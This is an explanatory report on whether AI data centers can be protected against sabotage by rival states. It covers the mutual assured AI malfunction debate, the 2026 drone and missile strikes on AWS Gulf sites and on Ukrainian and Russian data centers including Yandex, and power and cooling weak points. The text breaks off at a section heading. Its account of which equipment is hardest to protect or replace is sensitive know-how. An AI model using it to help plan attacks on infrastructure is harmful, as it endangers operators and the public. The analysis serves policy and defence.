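# Protecting AI Data Centers Against Sabotage by Rival States

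## The threat of sabotage and the reply that AI sites can be protected

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Since 2025, people in security policy have debated whether rival states would try to disable them. One group of strategists argues that any state racing for dominance in AI would provoke its rivals into sabotage, which means deliberately disrupting the project through hacking, insider tampering, physical attack or other methods. The usual reply is that the racing state could guard, bury, disperse or defend its sites well enough to make sabotage impractical.

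A government that believes it can protect its data centers from sabotage has less reason to bargain with rivals over the pace of AI. If it believes it can't, it has a reason to hold back, or at least to worry about how its building program looks to other countries.

### What a frontier training run uses

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its output is a file of numbers, called the model's weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the size of such files in the terabytes, small enough for anyone with unrestricted access to copy. Making the file is far more expensive, because it takes many thousands of advanced chips working on one problem for weeks or months. The word "compute" refers to both the chips and the processing they deliver.

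In the standard method of training, the chips exchange results at every step, so they need a fast network, and a fault in one part of the system can hold up the rest. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, which cooling equipment must remove continuously. The training run also needs data, software and a fairly small group of engineers who know how to keep it going. A rival could interfere with any of these.

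The largest AI data centers now draw about as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces, and nobody can keep a facility of that size secret by ordinary means. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes xAI, the company behind Colossus 2, as one of the builders sprinting ahead, with gigawatt-scale power and very large data centers around Memphis.

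### Why rivals might sabotage a bid for dominance

The argument for expecting sabotage comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). The paper describes a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, when one state makes a monopoly bid (an attempt to reach decisive AI superiority before others can respond), its rivals answer with preventive sabotage.

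The argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates it, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of restraint would do little to reassure rivals. In the paper's example, Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the technology was for peaceful purposes. Other powers would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival before it had produced any weapons.

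The claim about nuclear deterrence is the most contestable part of this argument. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a premise-by-premise analysis of MAIM published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives reasons to doubt it. These include that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks entirely, and that even an imaginative attack on missile launchers would probably leave some weapons usable, potentially dozens of warheads. The paper nonetheless gives MAIM's first premise a credence of about 70 percent, because its author expects China to become more aware of what AI can do. This is one analyst's judgment, but it shows how much the argument depends on what rival governments come to believe, regardless of what superintelligence could really do to a nuclear arsenal.

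The case for expecting sabotage must also explain why rivals would stop tolerating a lead that they tolerate today. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney observe that from 2022 to 2025 the United States stayed ahead while China followed only about six months behind, with no sudden jump. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this could change with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Once that begins, they argue, a gap of a few months could widen into an unbridgeable difference in capability. It could also end with nobody in control of the resulting system, which would alarm the leader's allies as well as its enemies. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for a rival to act.

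The last premise is that rivals *can* act, because AI projects are easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja point to billions of dollars of hardware in large, hot buildings, to lax security at most AI companies, and to a chip supply chain so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a short statement of the same position, adds that the data centers of a national superintelligence project would be easy to detect and target, and that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival nations.

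These premises imply that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage, and that a state that foresees this will hesitate to make one. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They think it matters little whether the victim can prove who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project should be enough to deter a state.

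Its proponents describe a ladder of sabotage that runs from covert to overt. Espionage is the lowest rung. It informs later action and can narrow the gap directly if the rival steals the model's weights. One defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, says such theft is arguably a similar kind of attack, since it reduces the leader's relative advantage. Covert cyberattacks and interference by insiders come next, and these can slow or spoil a training run while leaving the victim unsure whether it has suffered an attack or a fault. Open cyberattacks on a project follow, and then physical strikes on data centers. Pressure on the chip supply could be covert or overt, because a state could apply it quietly or by open blockade. The ladder is meant to let a rival signal growing alarm while leaving the other side room to stop.

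### The reply that sites can be protected

A threat of sabotage deters only if both sides expect sabotage to work. The reply is that the racing state could protect its AI sites well enough to weaken that expectation. It would design security into new sites from the start, disconnect them from outside networks, vet the staff and inspect the hardware. It could harden the buildings against damage and intrusion, and put some of them underground. Active defense, such as interceptors and jammers, would stop some incoming weapons. Dispersing compute across several distant sites would let the work continue if one were lost. If an attack did get through, the state would reconstitute its capacity by repairing or replacing equipment, or by moving the work to surviving chips.

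In the strongest version of the reply, the layers of protection together need only keep the time lost to any attack below the leader's margin over its rivals, so no single layer has to be perfect. The attacker also risks a war. A rival's threat is weak if it stands to gain a few weeks and might lose a city, so the leader can continue developing AI.

Advocates of American dominance in AI mostly assume that AI sites can be protected and seldom argue for it. The best known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure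 location, and the government would help build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He wrote one sentence about the danger at issue in MAIM: "We will need to protect the datacenters against adversary sabotage, or outright attack." He did not explain how to do this or whether it was possible.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the contenders would have a large incentive to disable enemy clusters before one of them gained a permanent lead. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, partly to avoid last-ditch military attempts at sabotage. Until then, the sites would have to rely on whatever physical protection they had during the most dangerous period, when a strike could still change the outcome.

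Aschenbrenner's detailed security program, in the espionage chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, is aimed at preventing theft. It calls for data centers disconnected from outside networks, with fortifications, cleared personnel and response teams on the level of the most secure military bases, and for the same protection at sites that run finished models. Much of this would also obstruct a saboteur who needed to get inside, but it would not stop a missile. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on a personal blog, Dubach says Aschenbrenner wanted nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centers. If so, he was relying on the threat of retaliation to prevent attacks that his physical defenses could not stop.

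Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI make the fullest case for a protected project in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data center builders. They concluded that existing facilities would be inadequate and that a national project would need a new, fully secure, gigawatt-scale site, with construction perhaps starting within months. The project would also have to work alongside offensive operations to disrupt similar projects in rival states. They suggest that a rival might wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal what it needs, and only then begin to obstruct the company's further work in ways it can deny.

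Harris and Harris acknowledge the obstacles to protecting AI sites, and their report supplies a good deal of evidence for the other side. American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, some of which could be used for surveillance or sabotage. Taiwan does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, and in their view nobody can add security to a site after it is built. They believe mitigations exist but are costly. Their report shows that protection would be slow to arrive, which is a problem for a plan that assumes time is short.

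AI Frontiers also discusses a national project in purpose-built, fortress-like data centers, but like Aschenbrenner, it focuses on preventing theft.

Official proposals have offered even less detail on this point. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. According to CSIS, Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the call in July 2025 and tied it to an expansion of nuclear power. Meanwhile, private companies kept building the large sites themselves. Aschenbrenner's predicted date for a government project has not yet passed.

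Concentrating compute is part of the appeal of such a project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling the country's compute under one organization would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. With national funding as well, a scale of training that Epoch had earlier considered for the end of the decade might be reachable by the end of 2027, at a lower annual cost, as a share of the economy, than the Apollo program. But if the compute is also pooled physically, a saboteur has fewer places to look than if it were dispersed.

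### The dispute between Wildeford and Delaney and the defenders of MAIM

Some of the strongest claims that sites can be protected come from people who are not urging anyone to race. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for example, assess whether MAIM describes how states will behave, and they doubt that it does. Besides protection, their reasons include that rivals may not know which stage of AI development should trigger a response and may not be able to tell when it has been reached. The saboteur could also be deterred, since the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

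Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move a training run to another facility after losing the first. They add that distributed computing and decentralized training may make an AI project less dependent on any particular building, and that a sufficiently motivated military program might put hardened data centers underground or in other places that are hard to hit. If measures like these mean an attacker can't be confident of success, the threat of sabotage loses its credibility. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to work.

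They also describe a strategy the United States could adopt instead of accepting MAIM. The country would harden its AI development, commit in advance to massive retaliation, and make it hard for an enemy to judge the state of the program or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without agreed limits, and they stop well short of recommending it. They give no cost, date or probability for any of the protective measures, and say only that these may be possible.

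Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to place underground easily for protection from conventional attack. They argued that defending against every weakness in the near term, including those in the buildings, the companies' security and the chip supply, would take significant time and effort and would "trade off heavily with competitiveness." A state that insisted on hardening would have fewer resources left for research, so the threat of attack would slow it even if no attack came. If it also ignored warnings and demands for transparency, it would confirm its hostile intentions and give rivals grounds for stronger action.

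The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sites as they stood in 2025 and what could change soon, while Wildeford and Delaney describe what a determined state might build. They could both be right, in which case what matters is whether protection can be ready before a bid for monopoly alarms rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja's "cannot easily" is also a weaker claim than "cannot." They advise states against hardening that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, as part of a wider argument for keeping both sides vulnerable. That advice would be pointless if hardening could never work.

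A real objection to strict security is that it could slow AI development. Situational Awareness concedes that it might slow a company by something like 10 percent, but argues that a country is better off progressing at 90 percent of full speed than going faster and having everything stolen. Aschenbrenner adds that imposing extreme security suddenly in a crisis would slow the work far more than building it up in stages. The same argument applies to sabotage if protecting against it causes a similar slowdown. But his 10 percent figure was an illustration based on ordinary security practice, and it may not hold for a measure like burying a gigawatt data center.

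Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raised a deeper problem for MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja take up. A state loses its program whether it halts under threat or races and is sabotaged. If the losses are about equal, the threat gives it little reason to stop, and even a modest chance that protection will hold makes racing look better. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still be useful against a state that could not be deterred, since it would make the riskiest methods harder to pursue and slow the bid. That position is defensible, but it is weaker than the original claim that rivals could stop a monopoly bid, and slowing one may not be enough.

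Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage can keep the peace only if security at the main AI projects is strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere with them. They favor an international halt to frontier AI and regard both a national race and a standing threat of sabotage as unacceptably dangerous. They list as open questions how effective sabotage would be and how long a state would need to build a new data center or make its own chips.

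### Denial, delay and what protection has to achieve

An attack can stop a project from reaching its goal (denial) or only postpone it (delay). "Deterrence by denial" uses the word differently, to mean denying the attacker the result he wanted. Those who favor racing ahead with protected sites tend to point out that an attack would only delay a project, while defenders of MAIM tend to stress that delay may be all a rival needs.

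Which argument is right depends on how long an attack would delay the leading state and how far ahead that state is. Suppose the leader would finish a decisive project some months before its rival, and an attack delays the leader while the rival's work continues. The attack changes who finishes first only if the delay is longer than the lead. With a six-month lead, roughly the gap that Wildeford and Delaney reported, the leader would still finish first after a two-month delay but not after an eight-month one. The same reasoning applies to Aschenbrenner's contrast between a two-year lead and a two-month lead. A state two years ahead can absorb several attacks with ordinary defenses, whereas a state two months ahead has to prevent nearly all damage.

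An attacker can also strike more than once. If each attack stops all work for two months and the attacker can repeat it every six, the project runs for only four months in every six. A training run that needs a year of computing then takes about eighteen months, assuming that saved progress survives. If the attacker can strike again as fast as the defender can repair, the work never resumes. A rival may value even a short delay, because it gives the rival time to negotiate, catch up or steal the weights. The speed of repair and the number of times an attacker is able and willing to strike therefore matter as much as the strength of the walls. Both papers predate the 2026 strikes on data centers, so their reasoning about repair times and repeated attacks does not draw on evidence from those strikes.

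A protective measure can change the calculation in several ways. It may prevent damage, as an interceptor does when it hits its target. It may shorten recovery, as spare equipment or a second site ready to take over does. It may force the attacker to use better weapons, mount a longer operation or commit a more open act of war, so that attacks become rarer or never start. Or it may only move the weak point. If a government reinforces the computing hall and the attacker targets the power supply outside it instead, the state has spent money and time without changing *D*.

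## What happened to data centers struck in 2026

Before 2026, there was almost no wartime evidence of how well data centers could survive an attack. Two wars have since provided some. In March, Iran hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on a large facility of its kind. From September, Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. Most of the sites in both wars rented computing and storage to ordinary customers, such as banks, shops and government offices, or carried their internet traffic. A few of the Russian sites also held computers for training AI.

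### The AWS sites in the Gulf

In retaliation for a joint American and Israeli military campaign, Iran struck Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, what AWS at first called "objects" hit one of its UAE data centers and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reproduces AWS's notice to customers. Firefighters shut off the building's power and backup generators while they put out the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power, and it expected reconnecting the site to take several hours.

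Late on March 2, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another drone had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the company listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. A small warhead can therefore disable far more computing than its blast destroys, because losing power stops every server on that supply and water can ruin equipment that survived the explosion.

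The outage lasted much longer than AWS first expected. On March 2, AWS expected that restoring power to the damaged Bahrain site would take at least a day, according to the copy of its notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026) shows that AWS was still restricting the use of its main storage service in the UAE on March 10. On April 1, MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on AWS, urged customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) to move their databases to other parts of the world without waiting for repairs. That month, damage to a second site in Bahrain took AWS's entire Bahrain operation offline. AWS had already stopped billing customers in both countries by April 30, when it told them to expect several more months of disruption, as Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike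 damage* (2026) reported.

Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim. Amazon did not comment, and its Bahrain service had already been down for months, so the continuing outage did not show whether a new strike had occurred.

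On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit part of its UAE operation, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). By then, most customers had restored their work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late October, almost eight months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

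Eight months is probably longer than the same repairs would take in peacetime. Fighting resumed in July, and Iranian officials kept threatening American companies' data centers. AWS may also have had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had left. But a state that lost a data center to a rival might have to rebuild under the same conditions, so peacetime construction times would be too optimistic.

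### Why the backup zones failed together

AWS had planned for the loss of a data center. It divides its cloud into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power supply, and the zones in a region are close enough together to exchange data quickly. A customer who runs copies of a program in two zones can carry on if one fails. On the first day of the strikes, AWS said that such customers were largely insulated from the outage (Cyber Security News, 2026), but then a second UAE zone failed.

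This arrangement works well against accidents, because a fire in one building does not make a fire in another building miles away any more likely. Suppose each zone has a 1 percent chance of a disabling fire in a given year. If the fires are independent, the chance that two particular zones both burn in that year is 1 in 10,000. That calculation does not apply to drone strikes on the same company in the same country, because an enemy who can hit one zone can probably hit its neighbor and has a reason to try. The chance of losing both zones may then be close to the chance of losing one.

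After the strikes on the UAE, two of the region's three zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but Pingoru's copy of the AWS notices shows that some of its services were disrupted because they relied on the other two. Cloud companies spread some storage and database systems over several zones so that they can survive the loss of one. With two gone, the remaining copies may be incomplete, or the system may be unable to determine which version of the data is current. Customers also moved work from the damaged zones to the surviving one, and AWS warned that they might have to wait longer for new machines. By September, AWS counted all three UAE zones as affected, according to the copy of its statement in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

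AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ means availability zone). Reuters first reported the statement, and The Times of Israel reprinted the story as *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The article also explains why customers in Bahrain did not lose more. After the first zone there failed in March, AWS advised them to move their work to other regions, and most did so in the several weeks before the second zone failed in April. Those who ignored the advice, or could not act on it in time, lost whatever they had kept only in Bahrain.

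A copy in a distant region would have protected affected customers' data. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, who recommended such copies two days after the first strike. He called them the cheapest way to protect data, cheaper than bunkers or stronger walls. Many customers keep their copies within one region because moving data inside a region costs less. Before March, that seemed sensible to anyone worried mainly about ordinary fires or power cuts.

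### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Starting September 23, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The companies include MiroHost and CityHost, which rent out servers for websites. Some Ukrainian data centers suspended operations, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

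Russia's defense ministry presented the targets as military. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report based largely on the ministry's statements, lists sites in Kyiv, including those of the data center company De Novo, the mobile operator Vodafone and the bank Ukrsibbank. The ministry said these sites gave the Ukrainian army fast internet connections or processed its intelligence. In late November it claimed a further hit, on the server rooms of MKM Telecom, as Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине* reported. On December 2 it claimed another, on a data center in the city of Dnipro. The extent of the damage there was still unknown when CNews published its report.

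Public evidence about the Ukrainian sites is thinner than for AWS or the Russian sites. Much of it comes from the attacker, and little of it covers how long individual data centers stayed down or how much data they lost. One reason the damage stayed limited is that Ukraine had already stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Russia, by contrast, requires companies to keep their data in the country, so their backups were within range of the drones Ukraine used to strike Russian data centers.

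### The October strikes in Russia

President Volodymyr Zelensky did not openly claim the first Ukrainian strike on a Russian data center, but he said of Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." The main target was Yandex, a technology company that runs taxi and delivery apps, a large cloud service and Russia's leading search engine. It also develops the language model YandexGPT.

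Ukraine hit five Russian data centers in eleven days. The dates below come from TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) and Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* describes the effects on the Yandex sites. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the state of the Sberbank site.

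| Date | Site | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Large fire; the whole site stopped |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | The whole site stopped |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Site still under construction; damage undisclosed |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VK, which runs a large social network | Damage undisclosed |

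Customers at first saw the Sasovo attack as a power failure, as they had in the UAE. Yandex's cloud service reported power problems in one of its zones from about 1:31 a.m., and the supply was still unstable 40 minutes later, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry, so the intended target may have been the plant, or both. There is less doubt that the data center in Kaluga was a target. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that the Ukrainian arms maker Firepoint said Ukraine had used the company's one-way attack drones against it.

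Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* lists the Kaluga data center at about 1.4 million square feet, with more than 3,800 server racks and a power capacity of 63 megawatts. It was the only one of the three Yandex sites that did not stop completely. The strike disabled several of its separate modules while others survived, which might reflect good design or only where the drones happened to land.

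Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, according to Hürriyet Daily News, but it lost all or part of three within four days. The assumption that failed in the Gulf failed here too, although the Yandex sites were in different regions of a much larger country. Distance between sites helps only if the attacker can't reach them all. It was not immediately clear why the air defenses near the sites failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the newspaper that Russia has too little air defense to cover its territory.

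The disruption made it hard for people to pay for things, order taxis and receive deliveries, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases. Yandex began moving work to its other Russian data centers and arranged for rival cloud companies to take some of its customers. Yandex said it restored most of its important cloud services within days, according to Báo Quảng Ninh.

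Yandex said its full recovery took six weeks. It told customers in a letter, described in Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026), that the emergency had lasted from October 8 to November 18. It told the newspaper that its key services had been running again by October 23, 15 days after the first strike. It opened new cloud zones in October and November and did not charge cloud customers for October.

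On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. It said the other 2.84 percent could not be recovered because the strikes had damaged the equipment too badly and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. TechRadar describes the 2.84 percent as a share of the data that the strikes affected, while Interfax describes it as a share of all customer data in Yandex's cloud, which would make the loss larger. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines. It later reported that it had restored access to 99.99 percent of files on Disk, its consumer file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

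All of these figures come from Yandex, which has a reason to reassure its customers. They are consistent with the visible return of many services, and Yandex also announced a permanent loss, which a company inventing good news would be unlikely to do. But the figures cover only services and files, not how many servers the strikes destroyed or whether the damaged halls are working again. The clearest outside evidence about the buildings comes from the satellite-image analyst Brady Africk, whose October 23 assessment appears in Mehr News' *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ؛ چالش تازه کشورهای حاشیه خلیج فارس* (2026). His images of Vladimir and Kaluga show damaged roofs and signs of repair.

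### Conflicting accounts of Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex has trained its AI models on three supercomputers it owns, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo and Galushkin at Vladimir. Both sites stopped operating completely. The machines use A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and sanctions make these chips hard for Russia to replace. If the strikes destroyed the supercomputers, this would be the first known military attack to remove a country's leading AI training computers.

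T-Invariant, a Russian-language news site that covers science, reported that data centers in Russia were out of action indefinitely after Ukrainian strikes. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarizes its investigation. The data centers cooled their servers with outside air. After the strikes, that air carried soot and other products of the fires into the server racks, causing short circuits. T-Invariant estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and that replacing the ruined chips would take years.

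Yandex's press office gave the Russian business outlet RBC a very different account, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. The press office said that the attacks had not damaged the supercomputers, that the company had removed all three from their old locations and was installing them at new ones, and that they would continue to train language models. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* repeated in November that the machines were undamaged.

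Even by Yandex's account, the machines stopped work for some time, because a supercomputer that engineers are still installing isn't training anything. The two accounts differ on what happened to the hardware. If Yandex is right, it lost the weeks or months needed to move the machines and restart them. T-Invariant's account implies that Yandex lost up to half a year on the servers it could clean and much longer on the chips it could not save.

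No public evidence proves either side's claim. Yandex had an obvious reason to reassure investors, since its shares fell 3 percent after the first strike. At that point it could not say whether the equipment at Sasovo was repairable, though a later inspection might have found that it was. T-Invariant's explanation is physically plausible, because soot can conduct electricity and a system that draws in outside air will also draw in smoke, but it does not establish how many servers failed. Africk's images don't settle the matter either, because they show roofs rather than equipment, and Mehr News mentions only Vladimir and Kaluga, while two of the three supercomputers were at Sasovo. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary, published five days after the last Yandex strike, expected a setback to Russian AI partly because the chips would be so hard to replace, but that reasoning holds only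 if the chips were damaged.

Yandex's account also depends on the machines being small enough to move. Chervonenkis ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021, but its measured performance would now place it about 101st, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can truck a computer of that size to another building with enough electricity, but it could not move a site that draws as much power as a city this way.

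### Restoring a service and rebuilding a site

Yandex's key cloud services were running again after 15 days, while parts of AWS's UAE region were still down after almost eight months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Yandex counted services, which it could run from other buildings, while the AWS figure is for a single region. Many AWS customers were back at work long before October because they had moved to another region.

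The strikes offer support to both sides of the argument over MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that AI projects would be hard to defend in the near term, and the strikes support that claim. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center, and Iran and Ukraine both closed large sites with weapons that cost far less than the buildings and equipment they hit. Wildeford and Delaney argued that a state could move its work after losing a building, and Yandex moved its work within weeks in a country under sanctions and at war.

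A frontier training run is harder to move than a cloud service. Engineers can split a taxi app or a bank's website into many small pieces and run them wherever they find room, but the chips in a training run have to stay together on one fast network. The owner can protect the saved progress by storing a copy far away, as Yandex's more careful customers did with their files. But to continue the run, the owner needs another idle cluster of about the same size.

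If such a cluster is ready, the delay might be closer to Yandex's two weeks. If not, the owner has to wait for repairs, and an outage like the one in the UAE would last longer than the roughly six-month lead that Wildeford and Delaney credited to the United States. Spare computing capacity may therefore matter more than the strength of any single building. But a company in a race will want to use every chip it has, and keeping some in reserve would slow it down.

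### How a frontier AI site would differ

Even Kaluga's 63 megawatts is only about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. All the data centers operating in the Middle East in August 2026, including the AWS sites, had a combined capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts, according to an estimate by the property consultancy Knight Frank cited by Mehr News. A gigawatt campus spreads its computing over several buildings, so a few drones would probably damage a smaller share of it, unless the buildings depend on shared equipment.

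Distance would also protect some frontier sites better. Bahrain and the UAE lie just across the Gulf from Iran, and the Yandex sites were within range of drones from Ukraine. A data center in Tennessee or far inland in China is thousands of miles from the other country's launch sites. The weapons that closed Sasovo could not fly that far, and firing a longer-range missile would be a far more serious step.

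These attacks also took place during wars. Ukraine struck companies deep inside Russia, which shows that having nuclear weapons does not by itself protect a country's data centers. But Russia had been attacking Ukraine for more than four years by then, and Ukraine had little left to lose by provoking it further. A country at peace that was considering bombing a rival's AI project would have to weigh the risk of starting a war, and the 2026 strikes provide almost no evidence of how it would decide.

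There is also no sign that Iran or Ukraine was trying to stop a rival from winning an AI race. Russia was not in a position to win one. A Kremlin-aligned university cited in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China, and even Sberbank's more optimistic estimate put it six to nine months behind. The commentary concludes that the strikes will have minimal effect on global AI competition.

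In April, Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and Nvidia. In October, its parliament speaker warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the threats and a sharp rise in insurance costs, though the UAE is considering spreading its largest planned campus across more of the country.

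## Power and cooling as weak points

The strikes of 2026 shut down many undamaged servers because their buildings lost electricity. A data center also has to shut down if it can't get rid of its heat. Power and cooling equipment is bulky, some of it has to stand outdoors, and the largest pieces can take years to replace. To protect an AI site from sabotage, a state therefore has to protect this equipment as well as the chips.

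### From the grid to the racks

A large AI site usually gets its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines. The lines end at a substation, a fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers can cut off a faulty part. Smaller transformers near the buildings lower the voltage again. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which contains batteries, and cables carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips.

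Engineers use the letter N for the equipment a site needs to carry its full load. An N+1 design adds one spare, so a site that needs four transformers has five. A 2N design has two complete sets. Cloud data centers commonly use one of these designs for transformers, batteries and pumps, and add diesel generators and often a second line from the grid. The spares help less against an attacker than against a breakdown, because the spare transformer often stands in the same yard as the others, where one attack could damage them all.

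A site that only trains models can manage with less backup power because no customers are waiting for answers. In a power cut, it loses the work done since engineers last saved the model, plus the time to restart. Its owner may therefore install fewer generators to save money. This makes sense if outages are short and accidental, but it is risky if a rival might cause long ones.

Batteries carry a data center's load for the minutes that generators need to start. At AI sites, they also smooth out swings in demand, which occur because the chips all pause at the same moments to exchange results. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 summary from the International Energy Agency, reports swings of more than half of a data center's rated server load within a second. Batteries can't replace the grid for long, because a 1-gigawatt site uses 24 gigawatt-hours in a day, far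 more than the battery capacity its owner would install for either purpose.

The equipment between the substation and the racks is the easiest to protect, because batteries, switches and cables can go inside a strong building. Transmission lines cross too much open country to guard completely, but crews can usually repair a line within days. Large transformers are harder to protect because they normally stand outdoors and need air around them to stay cool, and they are harder to replace because manufacturers build them to order. *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (Parfomak, 2014) found that high-voltage units made up less than 3 percent of the transformers in American substations but carried 60 to 70 percent of the country's electricity.

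### From the chips to the outdoor air

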